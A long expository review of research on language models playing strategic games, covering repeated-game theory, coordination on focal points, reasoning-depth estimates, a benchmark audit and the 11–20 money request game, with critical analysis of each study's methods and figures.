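The main difficulty is the assumption that predictions become accurate. Kang derives it from what economists call a grain of truth, the condition that a player's initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen. Such a player will eventually forecast well if they update their beliefs correctly, but the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds this takes. In some games the assumption can't hold. For example, in the lopsided matching pennies game that Gandhi and colleagues used, two players who each pick a definite response can't both predict correctly, because that would put them in an equilibrium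 without random play, and the game has none.

The theorem also promises nothing about cooperation. Kang's version of the prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| You defect | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is the dominant strategy in a single round, so a player who considers only the next move will defect no matter what they predict the other player will do. Two such players earn nothing in each round, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

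Now suppose the partner follows a rule: cooperate, but if the other player defects against you, defect for three rounds and then cooperate again. Suppose also that after each round the game continues with probability δ = 0.75. There is no fixed last round, so the argument from the ten-round game no longer applies. The expected payoffs over the next four rounds are

cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ ≈ 8.2
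defect now: 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5

The zeros are the best payoffs available while the partner is retaliating. After four rounds the partner is cooperating again in both cases, so the rest of the game is the same. Cooperating is better whenever δ is above about 0.42. Both kinds of player correctly predict that the partner will cooperate next, but the short-sighted one doesn't consider how the partner would react to a defection.

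### Inferring a whole strategy

Kang's second main theorem is about agents that do take this reaction into account. It covers a procedure called posterior-sampling best response, which has three steps:

1. Keep a list of strategies the other player might be following, with a probability for each, and update the probabilities after every move.
2. Draw one strategy at random according to those probabilities.
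3. Choose the plan that would earn the most against that strategy over the rest of the game.

A perfectly rational player would weigh all the strategies at once. Kang uses a random draw because language models sample their answers and don't reliably maximise expected payoffs. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the draw costs the player at most

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of each strategy on the list. D is the chance that two independent draws would give different strategies, so it shrinks as the player becomes surer.

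Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its partner retaliates and gives a 10% chance that the partner always cooperates. Then D = 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. While both players cooperate, the two strategies produce the same moves, so the agent can't learn which one its partner uses. But in about one round in ten, the agent draws "always cooperates" and defects, which tests the partner's strategy. If the partner then retaliates, the agent can rule out "always cooperates" and will cooperate once the retaliation ends.

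If every player follows this procedure, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the whole remaining game, in which later rounds count. For this to happen, the other player's true strategy must be on the list, and the agent's beliefs must settle on it or on strategies that would lead to the same payoffs. Each player must also carry out its chosen plan. Kang excludes a class of games, including rock-paper-scissors, in which play need not come near any equilibrium.

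Even then, the equilibrium may not be a good one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect forever, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Under the theorem, cooperation is possible for these agents but not guaranteed.

### Three decision rules on one model

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model, in five games. Two copies of the model played each other, with 20 runs for each combination of game and decision rule. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then continued after each round with probability 0.75. The scores cover rounds 190 to 200.

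The first decision rule was to answer directly, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off, and the second was social chain-of-thought. In posterior-sampling best response, the model picked its opponent's likely strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated several plans against that strategy and selected the one that earned the most.

One test counted a round as a success if the two moves were either an equilibrium of the single round or part of a cooperative pattern. This standard was easy to meet, since mutual defection and mutual cooperation both passed in the prisoner's dilemma. All three rules scored 100% in every game except "lemons", in which a seller chooses between high and low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. Direct answers scored 0% there and social chain-of-thought scored 100%. The prediction probably led the buyer to stop buying from a seller who was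 about to deliver low quality, which is an equilibrium but earns both sides nothing.

A stricter test counted only the cooperative pattern as a success. The prompt described the pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Direct answers and social chain-of-thought both scored 0% in all five games, while posterior-sampling best response scored almost 100%. Kang then repeated the test without showing the payoff table. The agents saw only their own noisy payoffs after each round and had to infer what each outcome was worth.

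| Game and cooperative pattern | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | Direct, payoffs hidden | Social chain-of-thought, payoffs hidden | Posterior sampling, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: both pick the prescribed event | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions: two sellers take turns running one | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
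| Samaritan: one player helps, the other works | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons: high quality, and the buyer buys | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Four of the five games fit the theory well. Their cooperative patterns require a player to pass up a higher payoff in the current round, and an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to do that.

The zero in the battle of the sexes is harder to explain. Whether the players always meet at one event or take turns, each round is an equilibrium of the single-round game, so an agent only had to predict its partner's choice correctly and match it. GPT-4 did this in 2023 with the same kind of prompt. If the target was to take turns, even two agents that met at the same event every round would have matched it in about half of the rounds. Something other than short-sightedness must have kept these pairs from following the pattern.

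Kang describes the comparison as adding different kinds of reasoning to the same model, but posterior-sampling best response also added a planner written in code. The model only had to name its opponent's strategy, and the prompt had already specified which one to expect. The near-perfect scores therefore show that this scaffolding works, but not that a prompt can make the model itself give weight to later rounds. A test of Qwen with its own reasoning switched on and no prescribed procedure would have been useful, since people would normally use a reasoning model that way.

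### Agreeing on a word without talking

When players meet only once, they have no history to learn from and must predict each other's choices from what each player knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a word game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words. They can't communicate, and they win if they choose the same word. To succeed, they need a focal point, or Schelling point, an option that stands out to both.

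In one scenario the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt tells both players this.

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has only one profession to go on, and the tailor can anticipate this |
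| Neither | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on anyone's profession |

Rocca and colleagues compared three prompts. One asked only for a choice, and another asked the model to think step by step first. The third was a theory-of-mind prompt, which asks a model to consider what the players believe or want before it acts. Researchers also use this type of prompt in bargaining. In this study, it asked the model what the other player would do, given what each knew about the other. Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games, covering every combination of 14 models, ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and the three prompts.

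Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, and its partner both chose the expected word in almost every game when at least one of them knew the other's profession, regardless of the prompt. When neither knew, Gemini struggled unless it had the theory-of-mind prompt. This is some evidence that a specific question about the other player can still help a model that reasons by default.

The other models did much worse. When only one player knew, most pairs agreed on the expected word in about 20–30% of games. When neither knew, most did so in 10–30% of games with the theory-of-mind prompt and in almost none with the other two. These percentages are rough, because each combination of model, prompt and knowledge had only ten games. For comparison, two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one of every 16 games on average.

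The two reasoning prompts only sometimes increased matches on the expected word, but they tended to reduce matches on other words. Rocca and colleagues treat those other matches as accidental, although such matches still win the game. If reasoning leads a weak model away from a lucky match, the model loses a game it would have won, even if its written reasoning looks more principled.

When only one player knew, failed games most often involved a mistake about what the partner knew. When neither knew, players often chose the word for their own profession, as if it would stand out to everybody. In many games, players reasoned correctly about what each of them knew but still failed to match. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines this kind of gap between beliefs and actions.

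Gemini's lead may be somewhat inflated because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the "shared" word in each list was one the model itself considered shared. The study had no human comparison group to show whether people would have picked the same words.

### Playing against strangers

Kang paired each model with a copy of itself, as did Rocca and colleagues. This makes coordination easier because two copies with similar prompts tend to make similar guesses, so an agent can predict its partner fairly well from what it would do itself. That wouldn't work with a person or a different model. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to test mixed pairs.

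Kang's theorems require all players to follow the procedure, though the players needn't be copies of one another. They also require each player's initial beliefs to allow for what the others actually do. Either condition could fail with a stranger. The experiments can't show whether the second holds in practice, because the strict tests supplied the partner's likely strategy in the prompt.

Akata and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. Social chain-of-thought improved coordination both with their turn-taking program, which was not a language model, and with the 195 participants, who could play however they liked. But taking turns is an easy pattern to spot, and the partner had no reason to hide it.

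Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, set a harder test using hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same action as the hider, and the hider wins by choosing the other action. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one. The model played 50-round matches against programs, some of which learned to predict its moves. One prompt told the model to give only an action. A longer one told it to estimate the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next action and work out the best reply before giving its own action.

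The longer prompt helped GPT-5.4 in one role. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per match as hider (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) and 1.7 as seeker (−1.2 to 4.5). Qwen2.5-32B faced a much simpler opponent, one that repeats an action after winning and switches after losing. Its score fell by 26.8 points per match as seeker and 31.9 as hider when the longer prompt replaced the short one. An ambiguous instruction may explain part of the drop as hider, but the drop as seeker was nearly as large.

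Xie and colleagues also looked for where GPT-5.4 went wrong. Given the histories of six matches, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When they also told it what the opponent currently believed about GPT-5.4's next move, that rose to 96.3%. In a separate test, they had GPT-5.4 estimate this belief itself before forecasting the opponent's action. This didn't reliably improve its forecasts, and its estimates of the belief were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct description of the opponent's belief than at inferring that belief from the opponent's past moves, which it would have to do against a stranger.

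## Step-by-step instructions across 22 models in one-shot games

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek matches, a longer reasoning prompt helped one model and badly hurt another. In a larger study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 22 models play 13 one-shot games, then gave 13 of the models the same games with a zero-shot chain-of-thought instruction. The instruction raised the models' estimated reasoning depth in about half of the comparisons and lowered it in the other half. The researchers concluded that the instruction helps weaker models and distracts stronger ones. Their tables give little support to that explanation and also raise doubts about the measure of reasoning depth.

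### The games and the two prompts

The ordinary prompt showed the model a payoff table and told it to maximise its own payoff by choosing a row or column. It ended with the instruction "do not include any thinking process". The chain-of-thought version replaced this instruction with a request to analyse the possible outcomes and explain the reasoning step by step. It did not give a procedure for the analysis, unlike the solved examples that Gandhi and colleagues used. Each model answered each prompt 30 times.

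The comparison is therefore between some written reasoning and none. Most of these models would probably have explained their answers if the ordinary prompt had allowed it.

| Type | Number of games | What the player faces | What theory recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 3 | Three actions each, mostly opposed interests | Random play |
| Cooperation | 3 | Stag hunts with different payoffs | Either action, depending on beliefs |
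| Mixed-motive | 3 | Prisoner's dilemmas, or close to it | Defecting in two of them |
| Sequential | 1 | The model moves first, and the other player sees its move | The middle row, by backward induction |
| Bayesian | 2 | One of two payoff tables applies, with known odds | The first action, whichever table applies |
| Signalling | 1 | One player sees the true table, the other a false one | The first action in both tables |

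Some of these games are easier than their names suggest. In economics, players in a Bayesian game must weigh what they don't know, but here the first action is dominant in both tables, so the odds make no difference. The same is true of the signalling game, and its prompts give players no way to send a signal. In the sequential game, averaging each row's payoffs also leads to the middle row.

### Turning choices into a reasoning depth

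Jia and colleagues estimated depth of reasoning with truncated quantal response equilibrium, a model from behavioural economics in which players make mistakes and stop reasoning after a few steps.

The part about mistakes assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. If action *a* has expected payoff U(a), its probability is

p(a) = exp(λU(a)) / (sum of exp(λU) over all actions)

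where λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. Take the first stag hunt in the opening section, where hare was worth 2.5 on average and stag 2.

| λ | Probability of choosing hare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

The other part divides players into reasoning levels. The share at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ) / k!

With τ = 1.5, for example, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the rest at higher levels. A level-k player here responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, whereas in the simpler version a player responds only to the level just below. *CHBench* (2025), another benchmark for language models, describes both versions. Higher levels also make fewer mistakes because λ = γk for some number γ, so level 0 always plays at random.

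A computer then searches for the τ and γ that make the observed choices most probable. Since all 30 answers come from one language model, τ stands for the average depth of that model's answers. Jia and colleagues use τ as their score for strategic reasoning.

The score means different things in different games. When an action is dominant, every level above 0 prefers it. If γ is large, the chance of choosing it in a two-action game is

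1 − e^(−τ)/2

which is 82% for τ = 1, 93% for τ = 2 and 99% for τ = 4. In these games τ measures how rarely the model slips, and 30 answers can hardly distinguish a τ of 3 from a τ of 4. Money-request games, by contrast, give each level its own best action.

In the baseline stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 8 each, and two who both hunt hare get 5 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 7 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Against a partner who chooses at random, stag pays 4 on average and hare pays 6, so level 1 and every higher level lean toward hare. When the payoff for a shared stag rises to 20, stag pays 10 on average against a random partner, and these levels lean toward stag. No level describes a model that always hunts stag in the baseline version, even though both players hunting stag is the better equilibrium. The formula's closest fit to such a model is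 a 50/50 choice between stag and hare.

### Where the instruction raised or lowered the score

Without the instruction, the reasoning models did best. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five, counting ties. Jia and colleagues left these three out of the chain-of-thought test because they already reason internally, but included QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which also reason by default.

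The table shows each model's average τ over the games that have an estimate under both prompts. Three estimates are missing, all from the low-stakes competitive game.

| Model | Average τ, ordinary prompt | Average τ, step by step | Games where τ rose | Games where τ fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) | 2.37 | 1.56 | 3 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.04 | 1.09 | 4 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.90 | 2.55 | 9 | 4 |
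| Claude 3 Opus | 1.87 | 1.33 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.38 | 1.63 | 9 | 4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.23 | 1.60 | 8 | 5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 3 | 10 |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 0.81 | 1.14 | 9 | 4 |

In total, τ rose in 81 comparisons and fell in 85. Of these changes, 21 were smaller than 0.1. For example, GPT-4o's τ went from 1.51 to 1.52 in the stag hunt with unequal payoffs.

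The instruction worked best in the high-stakes competitive game and the high-payoff stag hunt, where τ rose for 10 of the 13 models. It worked worst in the sequential game, the signalling game, the baseline prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt with unequal payoffs, where τ fell for nine models. The same model's τ could rise sharply in one game and fall sharply in another. Claude 3 Opus went from 1.13 to 4.26 in the baseline competitive game and from 4.23 to 0.56 in one of the Bayesian games. Taken literally, a τ of 0.56 means that Claude chose the worse action at least 28% of the time after reasoning, in a game where one action is always better than the other.

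### Does the instruction distract stronger models?

Jia and colleagues cite GPT-4o as a stronger model that did not gain. They suggest that such models may already reason internally, so an explicit request adds little or interferes. Their example is the baseline competitive game, where GPT-4o's τ fell from 1.54 to 0.51. However, its τ rose in nine of the 13 games. The ordinary prompt also gave GPT-4o very little opportunity to reason, since it had to reply with a number straight away.

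The other models don't fit the explanation much better. Llama 405B and InternLM had the same average under the ordinary prompt, but the step-by-step instruction mostly lowered one model's scores and raised the other's. A Granite model with 3 billion weights had the highest average under the ordinary prompt, though few people would consider it the strongest model in the table.

τ rose in 49 of the 65 comparisons where it started below 1, and fell in 69 of the 101 where it started at 1 or more. This is the one pattern in favor of the explanation, but noise alone would produce it, because an estimate that is low by chance will usually be higher the next time, with or without a new prompt.

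The estimates look very noisy. The three competitive games are nearly the same game with larger or smaller payoffs, yet Granite 8B's τ under the ordinary prompt was 1.43 in the baseline version, 0.00 with high stakes and 3.43 with low stakes. These gaps are as large as most of the changes attributed to the instruction. Jia and colleagues give no margins of error for τ.

A revised version of the paper, *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, published at NeurIPS later in 2025, adds tables that show a more basic problem. If γ is zero, every level plays at random, so any value of τ fits equally well. For the ordinary prompt, γ is zero to three decimal places in 79 of the 208 estimates. For GLM-4, it is zero in 12 of 13 games, and the fit in those games is no better than chance. The paper still reports τ values for GLM-4 ranging from 0.17 to 1.49.

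At least one other entry can't be right. In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, o1 has a τ of 0.14, which means it chose almost at random, but the fit for the same game is nearly perfect, which is only possible if its choices were almost entirely predictable.

### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

In the revised version, Jia and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps a model that starts from a sound strategy and hurts one that starts from a bad premise. They no longer claim that the instruction distracts stronger models. They support the new argument with one response each from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in the baseline competitive game. The table lists the payoffs of each choice against the opponent's actions 0, 1 and 2, in that order.

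| Choice | Payoffs | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 10, 0 or −5 | −5 | 1.67 |
| Row 1 | −10, 5 or 8 | −10 | 1.00 |
| Row 2 | 0, 5 or −5 | −5 | 0.00 |
| Column 0 | −10, 10 or 0 | −10 | 0.00 |
| Column 1 | 5, 0 or −5 | −5 | 0.00 |
| Column 2 | 8, −5 or 5 | −5 | 2.67 |

Claude chose its row by maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst-case payoff. Rows 0 and 2 tied at −5, and it picked row 0 because that row could also yield 10. GPT-4o applied the same rule to the columns, found that columns 1 and 2 tied at −5, and picked column 2 for its higher average payoff.

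Claude and GPT-4o both wrongly assumed that their opponent wanted to hurt them, but Jia and colleagues fault only GPT-4o for this. They credit Claude with correcting its own errors, though its "correction" repeats figures that were right the first time. They also call Claude's strategy sound, but both models made the choice that a level-1 player would make. If the column player chooses column 2, which has the best average payoff for that player, Claude's row loses 5, while row 1 would have won 8. These two responses can't explain why one model's τ rose by 3.1 and the other's fell by 1.0.

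Reasoning models that used more tokens did not reliably score higher either. In the same game, o1 averaged 7,747 tokens and had the highest τ of all, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 10,980 and had the lowest.

### An audit that overturned its own benchmark

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, show how easily such scores can be wrong. They rechecked the first release of their own benchmark, which covered 1,855 games among seven models, against the raw responses. The formulas they fit are closely related to those of Jia and colleagues, whose data they did not examine.

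The worst fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The code then filled in a default move without recording the substitution. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, and these substitutions made up 78% of Kimi's moves. The first release had described this as "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the default was to bid half of the item's value, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly.

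This matters for any test of chain-of-thought prompting, because asking for reasoning makes responses longer and more likely to hit such a limit.

Another error concerned the theoretical benchmark itself. In the bluffing game, each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, and either player may challenge the other's claim. Catching a bluff earns the challenger 4 points, and a false accusation costs 2. If a claim is a bluff with probability *p*, challenging it is worth

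4p − 2(1 − p)

which is zero at *p* = 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players bluff just often enough to make every challengeable claim a bluff one third of the time. They do this by always bluffing with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. Among players who hold 3 or less, the bluffing rate is therefore 2/3.

The first release put the equilibrium rate of dishonest claims at 34%, but it used the wrong payoffs for the game. In the last two rounds, the models' rate was 51.5% among real responses. The models seemed to have learned the equilibrium because their recorded rate fell to 34.4%, but that figure counted many empty responses as "honest" claims by default.

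The wording of the rules also had a large effect on GPT-4o-mini. When it held 3 or less, it bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% when the prompt gave only the payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed between 58% and 59% under all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A model's score under one wording may be a poor predictor of its score under another.

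Pechon-Elkins and Chun now treat λ as a summary of behavior rather than a measure of rationality. GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of all the models in the main experiment but had the highest λ. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium formulas they tried. λ also depends on payoff size, so if every payoff doubles, half the λ gives the same choices.

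Jia and colleagues' γ shows the same dependence. GPT-4o's value fell from 1.49 to 0.60 when the competitive payoffs roughly doubled, and rose to 4.08 when they shrank to about a third or less. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that γ depends on scale and rely on τ for this reason, but this does not help in the many cases where γ is zero.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Nie and colleagues avoid fitting a model of the player altogether. From the probabilities that a language model gives for both players, they calculate how much the players could gain by switching to their best responses. This quantity, called exploitability, is

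max over rows of (Aq) − min over columns of (pᵀA)

where A is the table of the row player's payoffs, which are also the column player's losses, and *p* and *q* are the row and column players' probabilities. It is zero only at an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divide it by twice the range of payoffs, so that doubling every payoff changes nothing, and count a result below 0.10 as a success.

In hide-and-seek, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. Suppose the hider picks each of the two actions half the time, but the seeker picks the first action 75% of the time. The seeker can't gain by switching, but the hider can gain 0.5 per round by always choosing the second action. Dividing by 4 gives 0.125, which counts as a failure. If the seeker picked the first action 65% of the time, the result would be 0.075, which counts as a success.

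By this standard, Qwen3.5-9B was weak even on small games. On random 2×2 games, it had a 34% success rate when counting the best of four attempts, while the plain maximin rule scored 72% on the same games. On 5×5 games, Qwen scored 2% and maximin 28%.

Nie and colleagues distinguish three regimes, including recall of famous games and approximate calculation. Recall does not fit Gandhi and colleagues' results. Approximate calculation appeared after fine-tuning. A model trained only on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games succeeded on 61% of 5×5 games, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

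The third regime is failure on large games, starting at about 12 actions per player. The fine-tuned model solved only 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It solved 95% when the researchers hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 table by adding actions that no sensible player would choose, so the size of the table was not the obstacle. Nie and colleagues call this regime an output failure because some versions of the model could not write a valid list of 12 probabilities. Invalid lists are at most part of the problem, since training with written working restored valid lists in 93% of responses but success stayed at 4%.

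Prompting for written working, without training, also reached only 4% on 12×12 games. Nie and colleagues report no such test on small games, where a step-by-step instruction would have been more likely to help. This kind of measure would also not distinguish between hunting stag together and hunting hare together in the stag hunt, since both are equilibria and would get a perfect score.

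## Money requests and auction bids: playing by theory or playing like people

In most of the games that Jia and colleagues used, several reasoning levels lead to the same action, so a player's choice shows little about how far ahead the player thought. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game in *The 11-20 Money Request Game* so that each level leads to a different action. Economists have recorded how people play this game and how they bid in auctions, where theory gives exact bids. Researchers can therefore compare a model's play with both theory and human play, and the two comparisons often give different results.

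### The 11–20 money request game

Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If the other player asks for 20, the best reply is 19, which pays 39. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut a request for 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the cycle starts again.

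Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other player, so it counts as level 0. That makes 19 level 1, 18 level 2 and 17 level 3.

Because the best replies go round in a circle, the only Nash equilibrium is in random play. Let p(n) be the probability that the other player asks for n. A request for n then earns, on average,

n + 20 × p(n + 1)

A request for 20 always earns 20. Players are willing to choose at random only among requests that earn the same, so every other request they use must also earn 20. This gives

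p(n + 1) = (20 − n) / 20

Setting n to 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 gives probabilities of 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15. A request for 14 would then earn only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19, so nobody asks for 14 or less.

The table compares this equilibrium with the choices of the 108 people in the original experiment. The last column shows average earnings, calculated by applying the formula to the human percentages.

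| Request | Equilibrium | People | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 at most |

Arad and Rubinstein concluded that almost everyone takes at most three steps of reasoning. The most common request, 17, was also the most profitable against these players. An agent playing the equilibrium strategy would average 20.3 against the same people, only slightly more than the 20 it could get for certain.

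### Trying to make models choose like people

Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave this game to eight models, in 1,000 separate sessions each, in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; a version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025). GPT-4 requested 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus nearly always requested 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet 20. GPT-3.5 varied more, but its average of 15.5 was lower than most people's requests.

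The researchers measured the gap between a model's choices and people's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of percentages and M is the average of the two, the distance is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The score is 0 when the two groups' percentages match and about 0.69 when the groups never make the same choice. A model that always asks for 19 scores 0.50.

| What the model received | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
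|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules only | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three examples, asking for 18, 19 and 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Three examples, asking for 11, 12 and 13 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Access to the 2012 paper | 0.13 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

All of these distances are statistically significant. The step-by-step instruction barely helped, and it moved Llama further from human behavior. Adding "This is very important to my career" didn't help most models either, and neither did describing each model as one of 143 real Americans, with details such as age, income and religion.

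The scores look even worse next to simple alternatives. Based on the human percentages above, the equilibrium mix would score 0.17, and picking a number from 11 to 20 uniformly at random would score 0.14, which is better than every entry in the table except GPT-4 with the original paper. Varied answers score better on this measure, and most of these models gave much the same answer every time. Even always choosing 17, people's favorite number, would score 0.33. Part of the failure is therefore that repeated runs of one model don't vary the way a group of people does.

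Gao and colleagues say that the models merely copied the examples, but some models seem to have continued the series by one step. After examples asking for 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1, and after examples asking for 11, 12 and 13, GPT-3.5 asked for 14 every time. Neither 17 nor 14 was in the examples. Claude 3 Opus's extra step happened to land on 17, the most popular human choice. GPT-4 went much further below the examples of 18, 19 and 20, averaging 12.5.

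The examples also gave the number before the reason. A model that follows this format gives its request before it writes any reasoning, and Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help. The examples therefore hardly tested few-shot chain-of-thought in the usual sense. The step-by-step prompt may have had the same problem, since the models had to return a number and a reason there too.

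Fine-tuning came closest to human behavior, reducing GPT-4o's distance from 0.50 to 0.015. This was the only result that the researchers could not statistically distinguish from people. But the training data consisted of 108 choices with the same percentages as the human data used for scoring. The result therefore shows that training can teach a model a known pattern of choices, but doesn't show whether the model could predict an unknown one. When the team ran the fine-tuned model again, its two sets of answers were 0.06 apart, four times its original distance from people. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large collection of human choices, had a distance of 0.20 from people.

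### Memorised rules and changed wording

Gao and colleagues suspected that models seem to play like people in famous games because their training data describes those games. They asked each model to state the rules of the "two thirds of the average" guessing game and of the 11–20 game, 100 times each. The models stated the guessing game's rules correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost never those of the 11–20 game. This shows that the models had memorised the rules of the more famous game, though not that their choices in it came from memory.

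The evidence on wording is more direct, because the requests changed while the rules stayed the same. GPT-4 asked for 19 in English but almost always asked for 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.1 in Spanish and 18.1 in German. Telling GPT-3.5 to play as a human made its play less like people's, raising the distance between them from 0.42 to 0.53, and telling it to play as a rational player had nearly the same effect. GPT-4 asked for 19 in either role. Claude 3 Sonnet's usual request also changed over time, from 20 in April 2024 to 19 in October.

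Both Claude models also sometimes misread the rules, writing that a player would earn the bonus by asking for one shekel more than the other player.

### Reasoning models in three classic games

All of these models came out before reasoning models became common. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models in the 11–20 game and two guessing games. They told the models to "act as a human decision maker" playing against other humans, and collected 100 responses from each model in each setting.

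They estimated an average number of reasoning steps, τ, much as Jia and colleagues did. The first column of numbers is for the 11-player guessing game, in which the target is two thirds of the average guess. In the second game, two players each try to guess a given multiple of the other's guess.

| Player | Two thirds of the average | Two-player guessing | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
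| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | not tested | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models think strategically while standard models mostly don't. The two guessing games broadly support this, but in the 11–20 game every model scored far below people. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about as well as people or better under a second method, which estimates the share of players at each level of reasoning. Its answers fell into two groups, so a single average describes them poorly.

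The human scores also cast doubt on the measure. They go from zero steps of reasoning in one game to more than three in another, and people presumably don't change that much between games. The 95% interval for the human score of zero reaches 1.09, and the interval for Claude Sonnet 4's score of 4.00 runs from 0.00 to 4.23.

In the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee count requests of 15 or less as random, although a player in equilibrium requests 15 a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's requests tended to be lower than people's. The model may have been reasoning through too many rounds of undercutting rather than guessing.

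One variation supports the suspicion about memory. When the target was four thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning leads to a higher number, τ fell to 0.95 for o1-preview and to zero for the other two reasoning models. Kader and Lee think the models' training data mostly covered versions in which the numbers go down. But people scored only 0.36 on the upward version, so it may simply be harder. With feedback over ten rounds, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash reached the equilibrium of 100.

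A high τ does not necessarily mean good play. In the two-thirds game, a player who takes four steps in the simple version of the theory names about 10, which is far too low to win against typical first-time human players. The prompt specified human opponents, so the extra steps lower the expected payoff as well as imitating people poorly.

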